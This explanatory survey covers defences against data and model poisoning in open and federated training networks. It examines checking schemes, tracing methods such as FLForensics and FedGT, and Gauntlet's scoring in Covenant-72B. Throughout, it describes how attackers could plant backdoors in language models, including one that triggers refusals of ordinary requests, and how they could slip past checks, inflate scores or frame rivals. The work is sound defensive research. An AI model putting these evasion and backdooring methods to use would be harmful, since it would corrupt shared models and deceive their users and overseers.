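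Verde, the system built on this library, gives the same job to two or more contributors. If their results match, it accepts them. If not, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the whole job. Suppose two contributors disagree after 10,000 training steps:

1. Each sends hashes of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. The first mismatch narrows the dispute to 100 steps.
2. Both repeat those 100 steps and send a hash after each one, which identifies a single step.
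3. Both send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. If they disagree about which operation belongs there or what went into it, the referee can settle the matter from the model's specification and the hashes they already agree on. If they disagree about what came out, the referee carries out that one operation.

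The contributors repeat about 1% of their work, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power the model requires. For a model with 8 billion weights, storing 100 checkpoints takes a few terabytes. Doing all the work at least twice adds more overhead. Arun and colleagues estimate that the total computation, with RepOps, is less than ten times that of training once.

Verde gives the right answer as long as at least one of the contributors assigned to a job is honest. If an attacker controls both contributors, their results match and no dispute arises. An attacker with a fifth of a network's accounts would get both places on about 4% of jobs if the coordinator paired accounts at random. That is far better than the 90% chance of escape under a 10% sample, but over 100 jobs the attacker will almost certainly get both places at least once. Adding a third contributor lowers the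 chance to 0.8% per job, but each job must then be computed three times. Verde therefore also needs a way to stop one person from opening many accounts.

Exact recomputation also prevents contributors from improving on the training recipe. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, see this as a drawback and score each update by its effect on the loss instead.

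### TOPLOC: checking answers

Checking text that a model has generated takes less compute than checking training. A model generates one token at a time, but it can process a finished answer all at once. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 around this difference. Contributors used the current model to generate answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a cluster that the company trusted did all the training. Contributors never sent updates, so they could not attempt model replacement.

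As the model generated text, each contributor's machine recorded a short code for every 32 tokens, calculated from the model's internal values. A trusted checker ran the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compared the values. This scheme, called TOPLOC, tolerates the small differences between graphics processors. The checkers tested a random part of what each contributor submitted. *TOPLOC* (2025), the paper that introduced the scheme, reports that each code takes 258 bytes and that the scheme detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, recording the codes slowed generation by about 1%, and checking could be up to 100 times faster than generation.

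A matching code shows that the right model has read the text, but not that it wrote it. A contributor could write the answer with a smaller model and then run it through the right one. The checkers therefore also looked at the probability the right model assigned to each token, since text from a smaller model contains many tokens that the larger one rates as very unlikely. An answer had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model assigned a probability above 10%. The questions came from a formula based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions, so nobody could pick easy ones. A contributor whose file failed lost its place and paid a penalty.

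Prime Intellect designed these checks against cheating, but they would also obstruct some of the poisoned answers that Blagoev and colleagues tested. An attacker couldn't set its own questions to teach the model that 2 + 2 = 5. A planted phrase is harder to catch, because the attacker could insert it and run the whole text through the right model, and a few unlikely tokens might not stand out among thousands of ordinary ones.

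An attacker who submits only the longest correct answers would probably pass every check, because the right model wrote them. INTELLECT-2 had a length penalty that partly addressed this, though it was added for another reason. Each prompt asked for a certain number of tokens, and the reward fell by 0.3 for every 1,000 tokens above or below that number. But contributors' machines ran the tests on programming answers, and the check on reported rewards required only that they lie within set limits, so a false reward within those limits would pass that check.

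### Proof-of-Training-Steps: checking the last layers

For training itself, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, try to reduce the cost of repeating a step. Their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, comes from the French research institute CEA List. The checker loads the starting weights and runs the declared batch of text through the whole model, but calculates new weights only for the last layer or the last few. It accepts the step if these are close enough to the ones the trainer sent:

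$$\lVert W^{\text{last}}_{\text{checker}} - W^{\text{last}}_{\text{trainer}} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

The checker sets $\epsilon$ from the differences between its own repeated honest runs. A check was up to three times faster than the training step.

In tests on four small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, the trainer declared a clean batch during fine-tuning but used one containing poisoned examples. One of the backdoors made the model refuse ordinary requests when a trigger was present. When a quarter of the batch was poisoned, this backdoor worked 69% to 88% of the time.

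In three of the four models, the last layer differed noticeably from the checker's version when only 10% of the batch was poisoned. In Llama-3.2-1B, the difference appeared only at 50%, although the refusal backdoor already worked 56% of the time at 10%. Checking a few more layers made the difference easier to see. The check also exposed trainers who secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps.

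The method requires the trainer and the checker to use identical hardware, which is a severe restriction in a network of strangers' machines. It also compares only the last layers. A trainer could compute those honestly from the declared batch and change an earlier layer directly without the comparison detecting it. The backdoor by Ersoy and colleagues changed only the second of four stages, so it would also go undetected. Seddik and colleagues tested poisoned batches and hidden steps, but not direct changes to the earlier layers.

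### Can checking 10% of steps suppress a backdoor?

The same researchers have since claimed that a small sample can be enough. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, rely on the tendency of honest training to erase backdoors. In their system, the model's owner chooses one trainer at random for each step and checks 10% of the steps. The chance that a trainer is chosen depends on its trust weight $W_i$. When a check catches a trainer, the owner rejects the step and cuts the weight by a fraction $S$:

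$$W_i \leftarrow (1-S)\,W_i$$

In one experiment, 100 simulated trainers, half of them hostile, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. The hostile trainers poisoned 30% of each batch with a 3-by-3-pixel patch to make the model label dogs as birds when the patch was present. After 10,000 steps without checks, the backdoor worked 99.52% of the time. With checks on 10% of steps, it worked 7.20% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 80%. The checks added 2.76% to the training time.

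The checks do little by themselves. Seddik and colleagues assumed a detection rate of 90%, so checking a 10% sample of steps stops 9% of the poisoned ones. This lowers the share of steps that poison the model from 50% to 45.5%. Most of the benefit has to come from the penalties, which make hostile trainers less likely to be chosen again.

With $S = 0.2$, the stated penalty seems too small to have such a large effect. If all trainers start with equal weight, a rough calculation gives each hostile trainer about six penalties in 10,000 steps, and hostile trainers would still do about a fifth of the steps at the end. Seddik and colleagues estimate that two poisoned steps could plant this backdoor and that it could survive 27 honest steps in a row. With one step in five still hostile, a run of 28 honest steps, which might remove it, would be very rare. The simulation may have punished trainers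 more harshly than the formula does, and someone should repeat the experiment before a real network relies on the result.

The checker was also simulated, with a 90% detection rate credited to Proof-of-Training-Steps. The paper on that protocol reports how far the weights diverged but gives no detection rate.

Even if the result holds, an open network may not meet its conditions. Hostile trainers must not know when training will end, or one could poison the last few steps and leave no time for honest training to erase the backdoor. A network that announces its training schedule does not meet this condition. A trainer who has lost trust must also be unable to return under a new name with full weight. The owner gives each step to one trainer, whereas federated averaging combines many updates at once. Nobody has shown that the figures apply to federated averaging or to large language models.

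### Zero-knowledge proofs for hidden updates

All these checkers need to see the model's weights, and most need the training data. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else about the matter. It could solve a problem that Sun and colleagues left open in 2019, which is how to cap the size of updates that secure aggregation hides. The contributor seals its update in a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital envelope, and proves that the numbers inside satisfy

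$$\sum_j \Delta_{kj}^2 \le M^2$$

where $\Delta_{kj}$ is the change that contributor $k$ proposes to weight $j$, and $M$ is the cap. The coordinator adds up only the updates with valid proofs and never sees any of them individually. RoFL and EIFFeL are two systems that combine proofs about updates with secure aggregation.

An attested program can enforce the same cap, but an attacker who extracts the signing key from the hardware can forge the attestation. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a secret in the contributor's processor, so tampering with the hardware doesn't help an attacker forge one. The proof would prevent model replacement in one round even when the coordinator can't read the updates. The attacker could still send any update within the cap, which would be enough for some of the text backdoors described earlier.

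In principle, a contributor could also prove that it carried out a whole training step correctly. Arun and colleagues, citing research from 2024, say that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. They give a figure of about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 125 million weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days, for a model less than a five-hundredth the size of Covenant-72B. Newer systems may be faster, but they would need to be several orders of magnitude faster to keep up with large language model training.

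### Correct training on bad data

When the coordinator assigns public text, a checker can confirm both the data and the computation by repeating the work. A contributor who swaps in poisoned documents or alters the weights afterwards gets a different result and fails the check. Poison that was already in the assigned text still gets through, because an honest contributor and an honest checker both train on it and get the same result.

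To repeat a hospital's training, a checker would need the patient records, which are supposed to stay in the hospital. Seddik and colleagues say this is why a federated network can't audit what went into an update. In their own system, every trainer has access to the prescribed batches.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a hospital could publish a hash of its dataset and prove in every round that it had trained correctly on that dataset, without disclosing the records. But this would leave the same gap as VerifiableFL's signed records, because a hospital that reversed its labels before publishing the hash could still produce valid proofs.

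## Can harm be traced to the contributor who caused it?

If a poisoned update passes every earlier check, the coordinator may learn of the harm only when the finished model misbehaves. It can then use the training records to identify who was responsible, a process called attribution.

Attribution covers two tasks, contribution scoring and tracing. Contribution scoring happens during training and measures how much each contributor improved the model, usually to divide a reward. Tracing starts after training, from one harmful output, and aims to identify the contributors whose updates led the model to produce it. A contributor with a high score may still have caused the harmful output.

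Both tasks require a record of who sent which update. Some systems, including the one Google described for phones, don't keep one. A coordinator with little storage could save only a hash of each update and rely on contributors to keep the updates. But a culprit could claim to have lost the update, and honest contributors who left months ago might really have lost theirs.

Contributors must also keep the same identity across rounds, or the coordinator can't carry their scores and penalties from one round to the next. Finally, the coordinator needs a test that reveals the harm, which for a backdoor means an input that contains the trigger.

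### The Shapley value

The usual basis for contribution scores is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Suppose a set $N$ of $n$ contributors trains a model, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy that a group $S$ of them would reach without the others. The Shapley value of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

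The bracket is the improvement when $i$ joins group $S$. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ if everyone joins in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average improvement from adding $i$, taken over all possible orders.

Suppose three contributors train an image classifier. Its accuracy is 50% with none of them, 70% with any one, 80% with any two and 84% with all three.

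| Contributor joins | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Second | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| Third | 80% | 84% | 4 |

Each contributor is equally likely to be in any position, so each is credited with (20 + 10 + 4)/3, or about 11.3 points. Their shares add up to the full 34 points of improvement.

Suppose one of the three also planted a backdoor that makes the model call a car a bird if the picture contains a small mark, called the trigger. No picture in the accuracy test has the trigger, so the attacker still earns 11.3 points. If the coordinator knew the trigger, it could define $v(S)$ as the backdoor's success rate. If that rate were 90% for every group that includes the attacker and zero for the others, the formula would give the attacker 90 points and the honest contributors none. The Shapley value can therefore trace this harm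 only after somebody has found the trigger.

The formula also takes a lot of computation, because $n$ contributors form $2^n$ groups. Ten contributors form 1,024 groups, and thirty form about a billion. Training a separate model for each group is impractical with more than a handful of contributors. The common shortcut is to build each group's model by averaging updates that the coordinator has already received, and to repeat this in every round. With 17 updates, about the average that Covenant-72B included per round, this would still mean building and testing 131,072 models each round. Randomly sampling the groups reduces the work but makes the scores less exact.

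Leave-one-out scoring takes much less computation. The coordinator compares the full model with versions that each omit one contributor, so it needs only $n+1$ models. In the example, each contributor would get 4 points, and 22 of the 34 points would not be credited to anyone. Gauntlet, the scoring system used for Covenant-72B, relies mainly on LossScore, which takes little computation and is based on how much an update lowers the loss.

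### Unstable scores

*On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) tests how much Shapley scores depend on the rule for combining updates. It covers more than 20,000 complete training runs on four image collections, with three or five contributors and eight rules, including plain averaging, the median and Krum. Nobody attacked the model. Every contributor had a similar mix of pictures, so the paper treats each contributor's share of the data as the correct share of the reward.

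Most rules led to fairer rewards than an equal split when the amounts of data differed, but an equal split was better than all of them when the amounts were almost the same. No rule was consistently best, but Krum was clearly the worst. Even with the best rules, individual rewards were off by more than 10% on average when the amounts of data were very uneven. Geimer and colleagues conclude that the scores may be unfit for real use.

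An error of that size matters when the score determines a payment. It would matter more if the coordinator treated low scores as evidence of sabotage, because some honest contributors would fall below any threshold by chance.

### Inflated scores

A contributor can raise their total Shapley score by joining twice. Suppose a contributor in the example above opens a second account with the same data, which adds nothing to the model's accuracy. Whichever of the two accounts comes first in the random order gets the credit, and having two accounts makes it more likely that one comes early. Averaged over all orders, the two accounts earn 14.0 points together, compared with the 11.3 the contributor earned with one. The two honest contributors drop to 10.0 each. Scoring therefore depends on admission control as much as robust aggregation does.

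A contributor can also inflate a score without a second account. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack for a participant with poor data who wants a larger reward. The attacker saves the last few versions of the shared model, predicts how it will change next, and sends that prediction instead of a trained update. Many scoring methods give credit to updates that closely resemble the combined result, as a good prediction does.

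They tested five scoring methods on three image collections, mostly with ten contributors. The attacker was usually the contributor who would otherwise have ranked last, and in one test the attack lifted that contributor to second place. In further tests with up to 50 contributors, the attacker ranked first in 14 of 18 settings. On two of the collections, honest training took between 7 and 271 times as much computation as the attack. Six countermeasures, including versions of Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, failed to stop the attack.

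This attacker wants money and leaves the model's accuracy almost unchanged. But some of the scoring methods also give high-scoring contributors more weight in the average. A saboteur could use the attack to gain weight with little effort and then send a poisoned update. Xu and colleagues did not test that combination.

### FLForensics

Tracing avoids the problem of the clean test by starting from a known failure. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present a method called FLForensics. (Yuqi Jia, the lead author, is not the Jia behind Proof-of-Learning.) Suppose a user reports that a model has labelled a picture of a marked car as a bird. The trace has five steps:

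1. During training, the coordinator saves the shared model and everyone's updates at regular intervals. In the experiments it did so every ten rounds.
2. After the report, it calculates how much each contributor's saved updates pushed the model towards answering "bird" for the reported picture.
3. It repeats the calculation for an image of random noise, also labelled "bird".
4. It groups contributors with similar pairs of scores, using a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
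5. Among the groups that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, it flags those whose influence was strong on the reported picture but relatively weak on the noise.

The score in step 2 uses the gradient of the loss. Let $x$ be the reported picture, $y$ the wrong label and $\ell(x,y;w_t)$ the loss of the saved model $w_t$ if "bird" were the correct answer. A small change to the weights alters this loss by roughly the gradient times the change. The influence of contributor $i$ is therefore

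$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot \Delta_i^{t}$$

where the sum covers the saved rounds in which $i$ took part, $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $\Delta_i^t$ is the update. A positive score means that the contributor made the wrong answer more likely. Before the calculation, the coordinator rescales every update to length 1, so the scores depend on direction and not on size. The score for the noise image, $s_i'$, uses the same formula with the noise in place of $x$.

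The noise image protects honest contributors who have many photographs of birds. Their updates make the model more likely to output "bird" for any picture, including the marked car. The following example has one saved round, a step size of 1 and a model with two weights. The gradient is (−4, 0) for the reported picture and (0, −4) for the noise image.

| Contributor | Update | Influence on reported picture, $s$ | Influence on noise, $s'$ |
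|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Honest, many birds | (0.7, 0.7) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Honest, few birds | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.4 | −3.2 |

The contributor with few birds has a negative score, so the coordinator leaves it out of the comparison. To separate the other two kinds, the coordinator divides each group's total $s'$ by its total $s$ and compares the result with the same ratio for all remaining groups combined. With 20 attackers and 10 bird photographers, the overall ratio is 28/108, or about 0.26. The attackers' ratio is 0 and the photographers' is 1, so the coordinator flags only the attackers.

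### How accurate is FLForensics?

Jia and colleagues tested the method against three kinds of attack on four image collections and one set of Twitter posts. Most tests had 100 contributors, a fifth of them hostile. In 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and dataset, the trace classified every contributor correctly as honest or hostile. In the worst cases, it flagged 3.8% of honest contributors or missed 12.5% of the attackers. A version without the noise image flagged 12.5% of honest contributors in many tests.

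The trace also worked where robust aggregation had failed. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor succeeded 68% of the time under plain averaging, 93% under the median and 95% under the trimmed mean. FLForensics found all 20 attackers in each case.

Saving 150 rounds of the CIFAR-10 run took 15.22 GB. Saving 150 rounds of Covenant-72B, a language model, would take about 48 terabytes, counting one copy of the model and about 17 compressed updates per round. That much storage is affordable for a run of this size. However, the experiments used only classifiers, and nobody knows whether the scores would separate contributors to a large language model as cleanly.

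Attackers can try to avoid a trace by poisoning less often or by using a less conspicuous trigger. The results below are for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Backdoor success | Attackers missed | Honest contributors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every round | 68.2% | 0% | 0% |
| In each round with a 50% chance | 54.5% | 10% | 1.3% |
| In each round with a 20% chance | 20.0% | 35% | 1.3% |
| In every tenth round | 11.6% | 0% | 12.5% |
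| Trigger in a random place each time | 10.2% | 30% | 0% |
| Trigger of 2 by 2 pixels | 0.1% | 100% | 12.5% |

Jia and colleagues argue that attackers can avoid being traced only by making their backdoor less effective. Their results broadly support this, but a third of the attackers behind a backdoor that worked one time in five escaped, and such a backdoor is still useful to someone who can try it repeatedly.

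These tests also leave out model replacement, an attack that needs only one round. If the coordinator saves every tenth round, it has a 90% chance of missing the attacker's update. Saving every round would prevent this but take ten times the storage. A lone attacker is also hard to identify by clustering, because the experiments set the minimum group size at seven. FLForensics assesses ungrouped contributors individually, but Jia and colleagues tested only networks in which at least 10% of contributors were hostile.

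The proof that the scores separate attackers from honest contributors assumes that, in every saved round, each attacker's update pushes the model towards the wrong answer at least as strongly as any honest update. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and it excludes attackers who poison only some of the rounds. The proof also requires every contributor to take part in every saved round, and treats the loss as linear near the current weights.

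### Ordinary mistakes

FLForensics works only if a targeted attack caused the reported error. All models make ordinary mistakes, most of which are nobody's fault. An attack that makes a model worse at everything causes similar errors, and FLForensics could not trace such an attack.

If any group has a positive influence on the reported error, the rule in step 5 always flags somebody, because the overall ratio is an average of the groups' ratios and at least one group must be at or below it. For example, the backdoor with the 2-by-2-pixel trigger almost never worked, so there was no successful attack to trace, but the method still flagged ten honest contributors and cleared all 20 attackers.

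Jia and colleagues therefore suggest a preliminary check. If every suspicious group has about the same influence on the reported picture as on the noise, the coordinator treats the error as an ordinary mistake and stops. In a test with 50 errors of each kind, the check correctly identified 96% of the errors caused by the attack and 98% of the ordinary ones.

That may not be enough if ordinary mistakes are much more common than backdoor attacks. If users report 1,000 ordinary mistakes and 10 caused by a backdoor, then at these rates the coordinator would start about 20 traces from innocent errors and 10 from real attacks. It should at least confirm that the suspected trigger also works on other pictures before it accuses anyone.

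### The conflict with secure aggregation

Both the Shapley value and FLForensics need separate updates, and secure aggregation shows the coordinator only their sum. From the sum, the coordinator can still calculate how much a whole round pushed the model towards the wrong answer. It could then check whether the same few organisations took part in all the worst rounds, which would make them suspects. This would not work on a fleet of phones, where each phone may take part only once.

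Turning off secure aggregation makes tracing possible but exposes contributors' private data, because a server can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a single update. Saving the updates extends this risk beyond training. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that someone who later breaks into the server could read the saved updates.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise based on group testing, a technique for finding a few infected people without testing everyone individually. The coordinator puts contributors into overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each group. It sees each group's combined model and tests it for signs of poisoning.

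Suppose there are five contributors, with 1, 2 and 4 in group A and 2, 3 and 5 in group B. If A's model looks normal and B's looks poisoned, contributors 1, 2 and 4 are probably honest, and the attacker is 3 or 5. If both models look poisoned, the simplest explanation is that the attacker is contributor 2, the only member of both groups. More groups would narrow the search.

The overlap creates a privacy problem, because the coordinator can subtract one group's sum from another's. If one group contained contributors 1, 2 and 3 and another contained only 1 and 2, the difference would be contributor 3's update. The groups therefore have to be chosen with care. Let $A$ be a table with a row for each group and a column for each contributor, containing 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The coordinator can multiply the groups' sums by any numbers $b$ and add them up. The level of privacy is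 the smallest number of contributors whose updates can remain in such a combination:

$$r = \min_{b:\; bA \neq 0} \big|\{\,k : (bA)_k \neq 0\,\}\big|$$

With 15 contributors in eight groups of four, $r$ is 4, so each contributor has the same privacy as in secure aggregation with three others instead of fourteen. With 30 contributors in twelve groups of six, $r$ is 6.

### How well does FedGT find attackers?

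The coordinator uses 100 examples of its own to measure the accuracy of each group's model. It also reduces part of the model's weights to a single number that captures the largest differences between groups. It then sorts the groups into clusters and treats the most accurate cluster as clean and the others as contaminated. Finally, it works out which contributors best explain this pattern. One version flags only as many contributors as the estimated number of attackers, while a stricter version flags everyone whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold.

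In one experiment, five of 15 contributors labelled their CIFAR-10 pictures of horses as deer. Without a defence, the model misclassified nearly 40% of horses as deer. The first version of FedGT reduced this to 18.3% and the stricter version to 5.3%, compared with 25.2% for a form of robust aggregation that also works with hidden updates. FedGT added little communication because it ran its test in only one round.

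FedGT's verdicts on individual contributors were less reliable than these figures suggest. Xhemrishi and colleagues report an error score equal to half the share of contributors that FedGT misjudged, either by flagging honest ones or by missing malicious ones. The CIFAR-10 scores imply that the first version misjudged between two and three of the 15 contributors on average, and the stricter version about four. On skin photographs from several clinics, the stricter version misjudged about six. Such errors may be tolerable when the only penalty is exclusion from one training run, but not when contributors lose a deposit or are publicly accused.

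Many of the false alarms on the skin photographs involved contributors whose pictures differed greatly from the rest. Excluding these contributors sometimes improved the model, which the paper counts as a benefit, but the exclusion would be hard to explain to a clinic that had done nothing wrong.

FedGT can also handle only a limited number of attackers, about five among 15 contributors and about eight among 30. With more attackers, every group is likely to contain one, and if every group tests positive, FedGT flags all the contributors. The computation needed to identify the attackers grows exponentially with the number of groups, so Xhemrishi and colleagues limit their claims to networks of fewer than 50 contributors.

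They assume that attackers corrupt their data before training and then follow the procedure. But an attacker who controls the software could behave honestly in the test round and start poisoning afterwards. Because the group test measures ordinary accuracy, it would probably miss a backdoor with a hidden trigger, as a clean Shapley score does.

It may be possible to combine the two methods. The influence score in FLForensics is a sum over the entries of an update, so without the rescaling, the score of a group's combined update equals the sum of its members' scores:

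$$-\nabla \ell(x,y;w_t) \cdot \sum_{k \in G} \Delta_k^t \;=\; \sum_{k \in G} \big(-\nabla \ell(x,y;w_t) \cdot \Delta_k^t\big)$$

A coordinator could save the summed updates of overlapping groups during training and wait for someone to report a backdoor. It could then score each group by its response to the trigger, instead of by accuracy, and look for the contributors who best explain the scores. Neither team has tried this. Saving the sums would weaken privacy in every saved round, and large updates could distort the scores because the coordinator couldn't rescale them individually.

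### After a trace

The simplest response is to exclude the culprit, though this achieves little if a new identity is easy to get. If the network holds deposits, it can also confiscate the culprit's, but this calls for stronger evidence than exclusion does. In the worst of FLForensics's main tests, three of the 80 honest contributors would have lost their deposits. In an open run on public data, the accused could check the case against them, because anyone with the saved updates can repeat the calculation. A network that keeps updates private would have to publish them or ask everyone to trust the coordinator.

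Neither penalty repairs the model. The coordinator can't just subtract the attacker's updates, because honest contributors have since trained on the poisoned model and their updates responded to the attack. Suppose an attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and honest updates gradually bring it back to 0.50. Subtracting the attacker's 0.03 would then leave the weight at 0.47, which is 0.03 too low.

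Retraining without the contributors identified as attackers avoids this problem. Jia and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 run in which the trace had missed two of the 20 attackers. The attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 81.9% to 82.8%. Retraining a small classifier takes little compute, but retraining Covenant-72B would mean repeating the whole run with whichever contributors were still willing to take part.

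FedRecover, a 2023 method, uses the saved history to rebuild a clean model with much less work from the contributors. The coordinator could also return to a version saved before the attack, but would lose all honest contributions made since then. Training further on good examples takes even less work, but the gradual backdoor by Ersoy and colleagues survived it.

### Discarded identities and framed contributors

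A trace may lead only to an abandoned account, because an attacker can join, poison the model and leave before anyone discovers the harm. Contributors to Agora's public run came and went constantly, so leaving early would not have looked suspicious. Linking accounts to a licence, a contract or a particular processor would make identities harder to abandon.

A trace can also lead to the wrong person. If malware on an honest owner's phone sends a poisoned update, the records correctly show that the update came from that phone. The coordinator should disconnect the phone, but confiscating the owner's deposit would punish a victim.

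An attacker might deliberately frame someone by choosing which picture to report, since every score in FLForensics depends on that picture. In a run with public updates, the attacker could calculate everyone's scores in advance and search for an altered picture that the model gets wrong and that makes a rival look guilty. Jia and colleagues leave the problem of tracing from such crafted inputs to future work. Asking for several inputs from unconnected users would make framing harder.

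When the coordinator assigns public text, even an accurate trace may point to an innocent contributor who happened to receive poisoned web pages and so pushed the model towards the backdoor. The coordinator should then trace the harm to the text, not to the people. Jia and colleagues also tested a version of FLForensics that scores individual training examples. In a set of about 20,000 pictures, a tenth of them poisoned, it missed 0.5% of the poisoned pictures and flagged 0.8% of the clean ones. Flagging a clean picture matters less than accusing an innocent person, because discarding a few clean pictures harms nobody.

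### Shared blame and late discovery

Attackers can divide the work so that no single contribution looks decisive. Suppose two of them plant the same backdoor, and either one's updates would have been enough. Leave-one-out scoring gives both a score of zero, because the backdoor still works when the coordinator removes either of them. The Shapley value splits the blame between them, so if the backdoor works 90% of the time, each attacker gets 45 points. But if a thousand identities share the work, each gets only 0.09 points, which would be hard to distinguish from the variation among honest contributors.

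FLForensics works against groups of attackers who poison in every round, and it missed only 5% of them when they made up 40% of the network. It has less evidence if each identity appears once or twice, because it adds up a contributor's influence over many saved rounds.

Investigators can't trace harm until someone notices it. A phone owner may see nothing odd about a keyboard that suggests a certain brand after a certain sentence. A backdoor with a rare trigger may stay hidden until the attacker uses it, and the only person who sees the result may be a victim who doesn't know the model is at fault.

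If the backdoor is discovered after the model is released, the network may already have returned the deposits and deleted the updates. If the organisers have published the model's weights, they can't recall the copies. They can release a repaired version and warn users of the old one, but the attacker can still use the backdoor wherever the old version is running.

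## What do open training networks in operation rely on?

Tracing usually starts after people have begun using the model. Open networks that train language models therefore put most of their effort into checks during training. Gauntlet, the system used for Templar-1B and Covenant-72B, tests whether an update improves the model. Agora inspects a contributor's machine and software before admission. IOTA has validators repeat part of a contributor's work. Most of what is known about these checks comes from the companies that built them.

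### How Gauntlet scores an update

In a Gauntlet run, contributors upload their pseudo-gradients to online storage during a short window at the end of each round, and validators score these uploads. Both groups take part through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for AI work. Validators deposit tokens and face penalties for dishonest or faulty scoring.

The main score measures how much an update lowers the model's error:

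$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t - \beta\,\Delta_p,\, D)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the shared model, $\Delta_p$ is the pseudo-gradient from contributor $p$, $D$ is a random sample of the training text, $L$ is the loss and $\beta$ is the size of a trial step. If the loss on the sample falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. A single update is noisier than an average of many, so Lidin and colleagues set $\beta$ below the learning rate. Larger steps were more likely to raise the loss and gave inconsistent rankings of contributors.

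Even so, a contributor who does the same thing every round can get very different scores. The ranking of contributors within a round is more reliable, so the validator feeds only that ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

A good LossScore doesn't prove that a contributor did any work. Every update is public, so anyone can copy one before the window closes. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor some text for the round, $D_p$. The validator checks whether the update helps more on that text than on random text, and keeps a running average of the results:

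$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_p) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{rand}})\big)$$

Each comparison counts as +1 or −1, and $\gamma$ determines how slowly old results fade. If a contributor trains on the assigned text and wins 80% of the comparisons, $\mu_p$ settles near 0.6. A copier wins about half of them, so $\mu_p$ stays near zero. The test also discourages people from sending the same update from two accounts. To pass with both, they would have to train on the text assigned to each account, which is as much work as two honest updates.

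Checks that need less computation cover more contributors and penalise anyone who uploads at the wrong time, sends data in the wrong format or works from an outdated model. To test for an outdated model, the validator asks for two weights from every tensor (a block of weights), averages their distance from its own values and divides by the learning rate. In Templar-1B, each round moved every weight by the learning rate, so the result is roughly the number of rounds the contributor is behind. A result above three is a failure. Each failure multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to less than a quarter. This quickly removes machines that can't keep up, but a saboteur can pass the test by downloading the current model and copying the right values from it.

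### Payment and influence

A contributor's overall score, $s_p$, is $\mu_p$ times the OpenSkill rating. The validator then works out each contributor's share of the payments:

$$x_p = \frac{(s_p - s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (s_k - s_{\min})^2}$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score. Squaring the scores is meant to discourage people from dividing their hardware among many accounts. Suppose the lowest score is zero. One account that scores 10 earns 100 units, while ten accounts that score 1 each earn only 10 units in total.

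But an account with a tenth of the hardware may get more than a tenth of the score. If each of the ten accounts scored 4, together they would earn 160 units, more than the undivided account. Splitting breaks even when each account scores $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 32%, of the undivided account's score. Lidin and colleagues do not report how scores change when people split their hardware.

A saboteur also cares more about influence over the model than about payment, and the squared scores do not determine influence. In Templar-1B, the 15 contributors with the highest scores each supplied a fifteenth of the combined update. This selection favours an attacker with good hardware. Suppose an attacker runs eight well-equipped accounts alongside 30 honest contributors. If all eight reach the top 15, the attacker supplies 53% of the update with 21% of the accounts.

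### Templar-1B and Covenant-72B

Anyone with an internet connection could register, without approval or identification, to help train Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion weights. Training ran for 20,000 rounds, and validators could test only five contributors per round. The standard script processed about 400,000 tokens per contributor in each round, but contributors could train on more text or change the settings, so Lidin and colleagues can only estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the same as a conventionally trained model after an equal number of steps.

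In a simulation, the rating system gave a higher rating to a contributor who trained on twice the usual amount of text, and a lower one to a contributor who had fallen three rounds behind. Neither simulated contributor was trying to damage the model.

Covenant-72B used Gauntlet for a model about 60 times as large. It ran for roughly 6,190 rounds, each with 20 minutes for training and about another 70 seconds for exchanging updates. The organisers combined at most 20 updates per round.

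The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Meta's model. Training with strangers evidently did not ruin the model's general ability, but neither test would reveal a backdoor.

The figure of at least 70 contributors is a count of account identifiers. Lidin and colleagues call it a minimum because identifiers can change hands, but one person can also hold several, so the number of people could be below 70.

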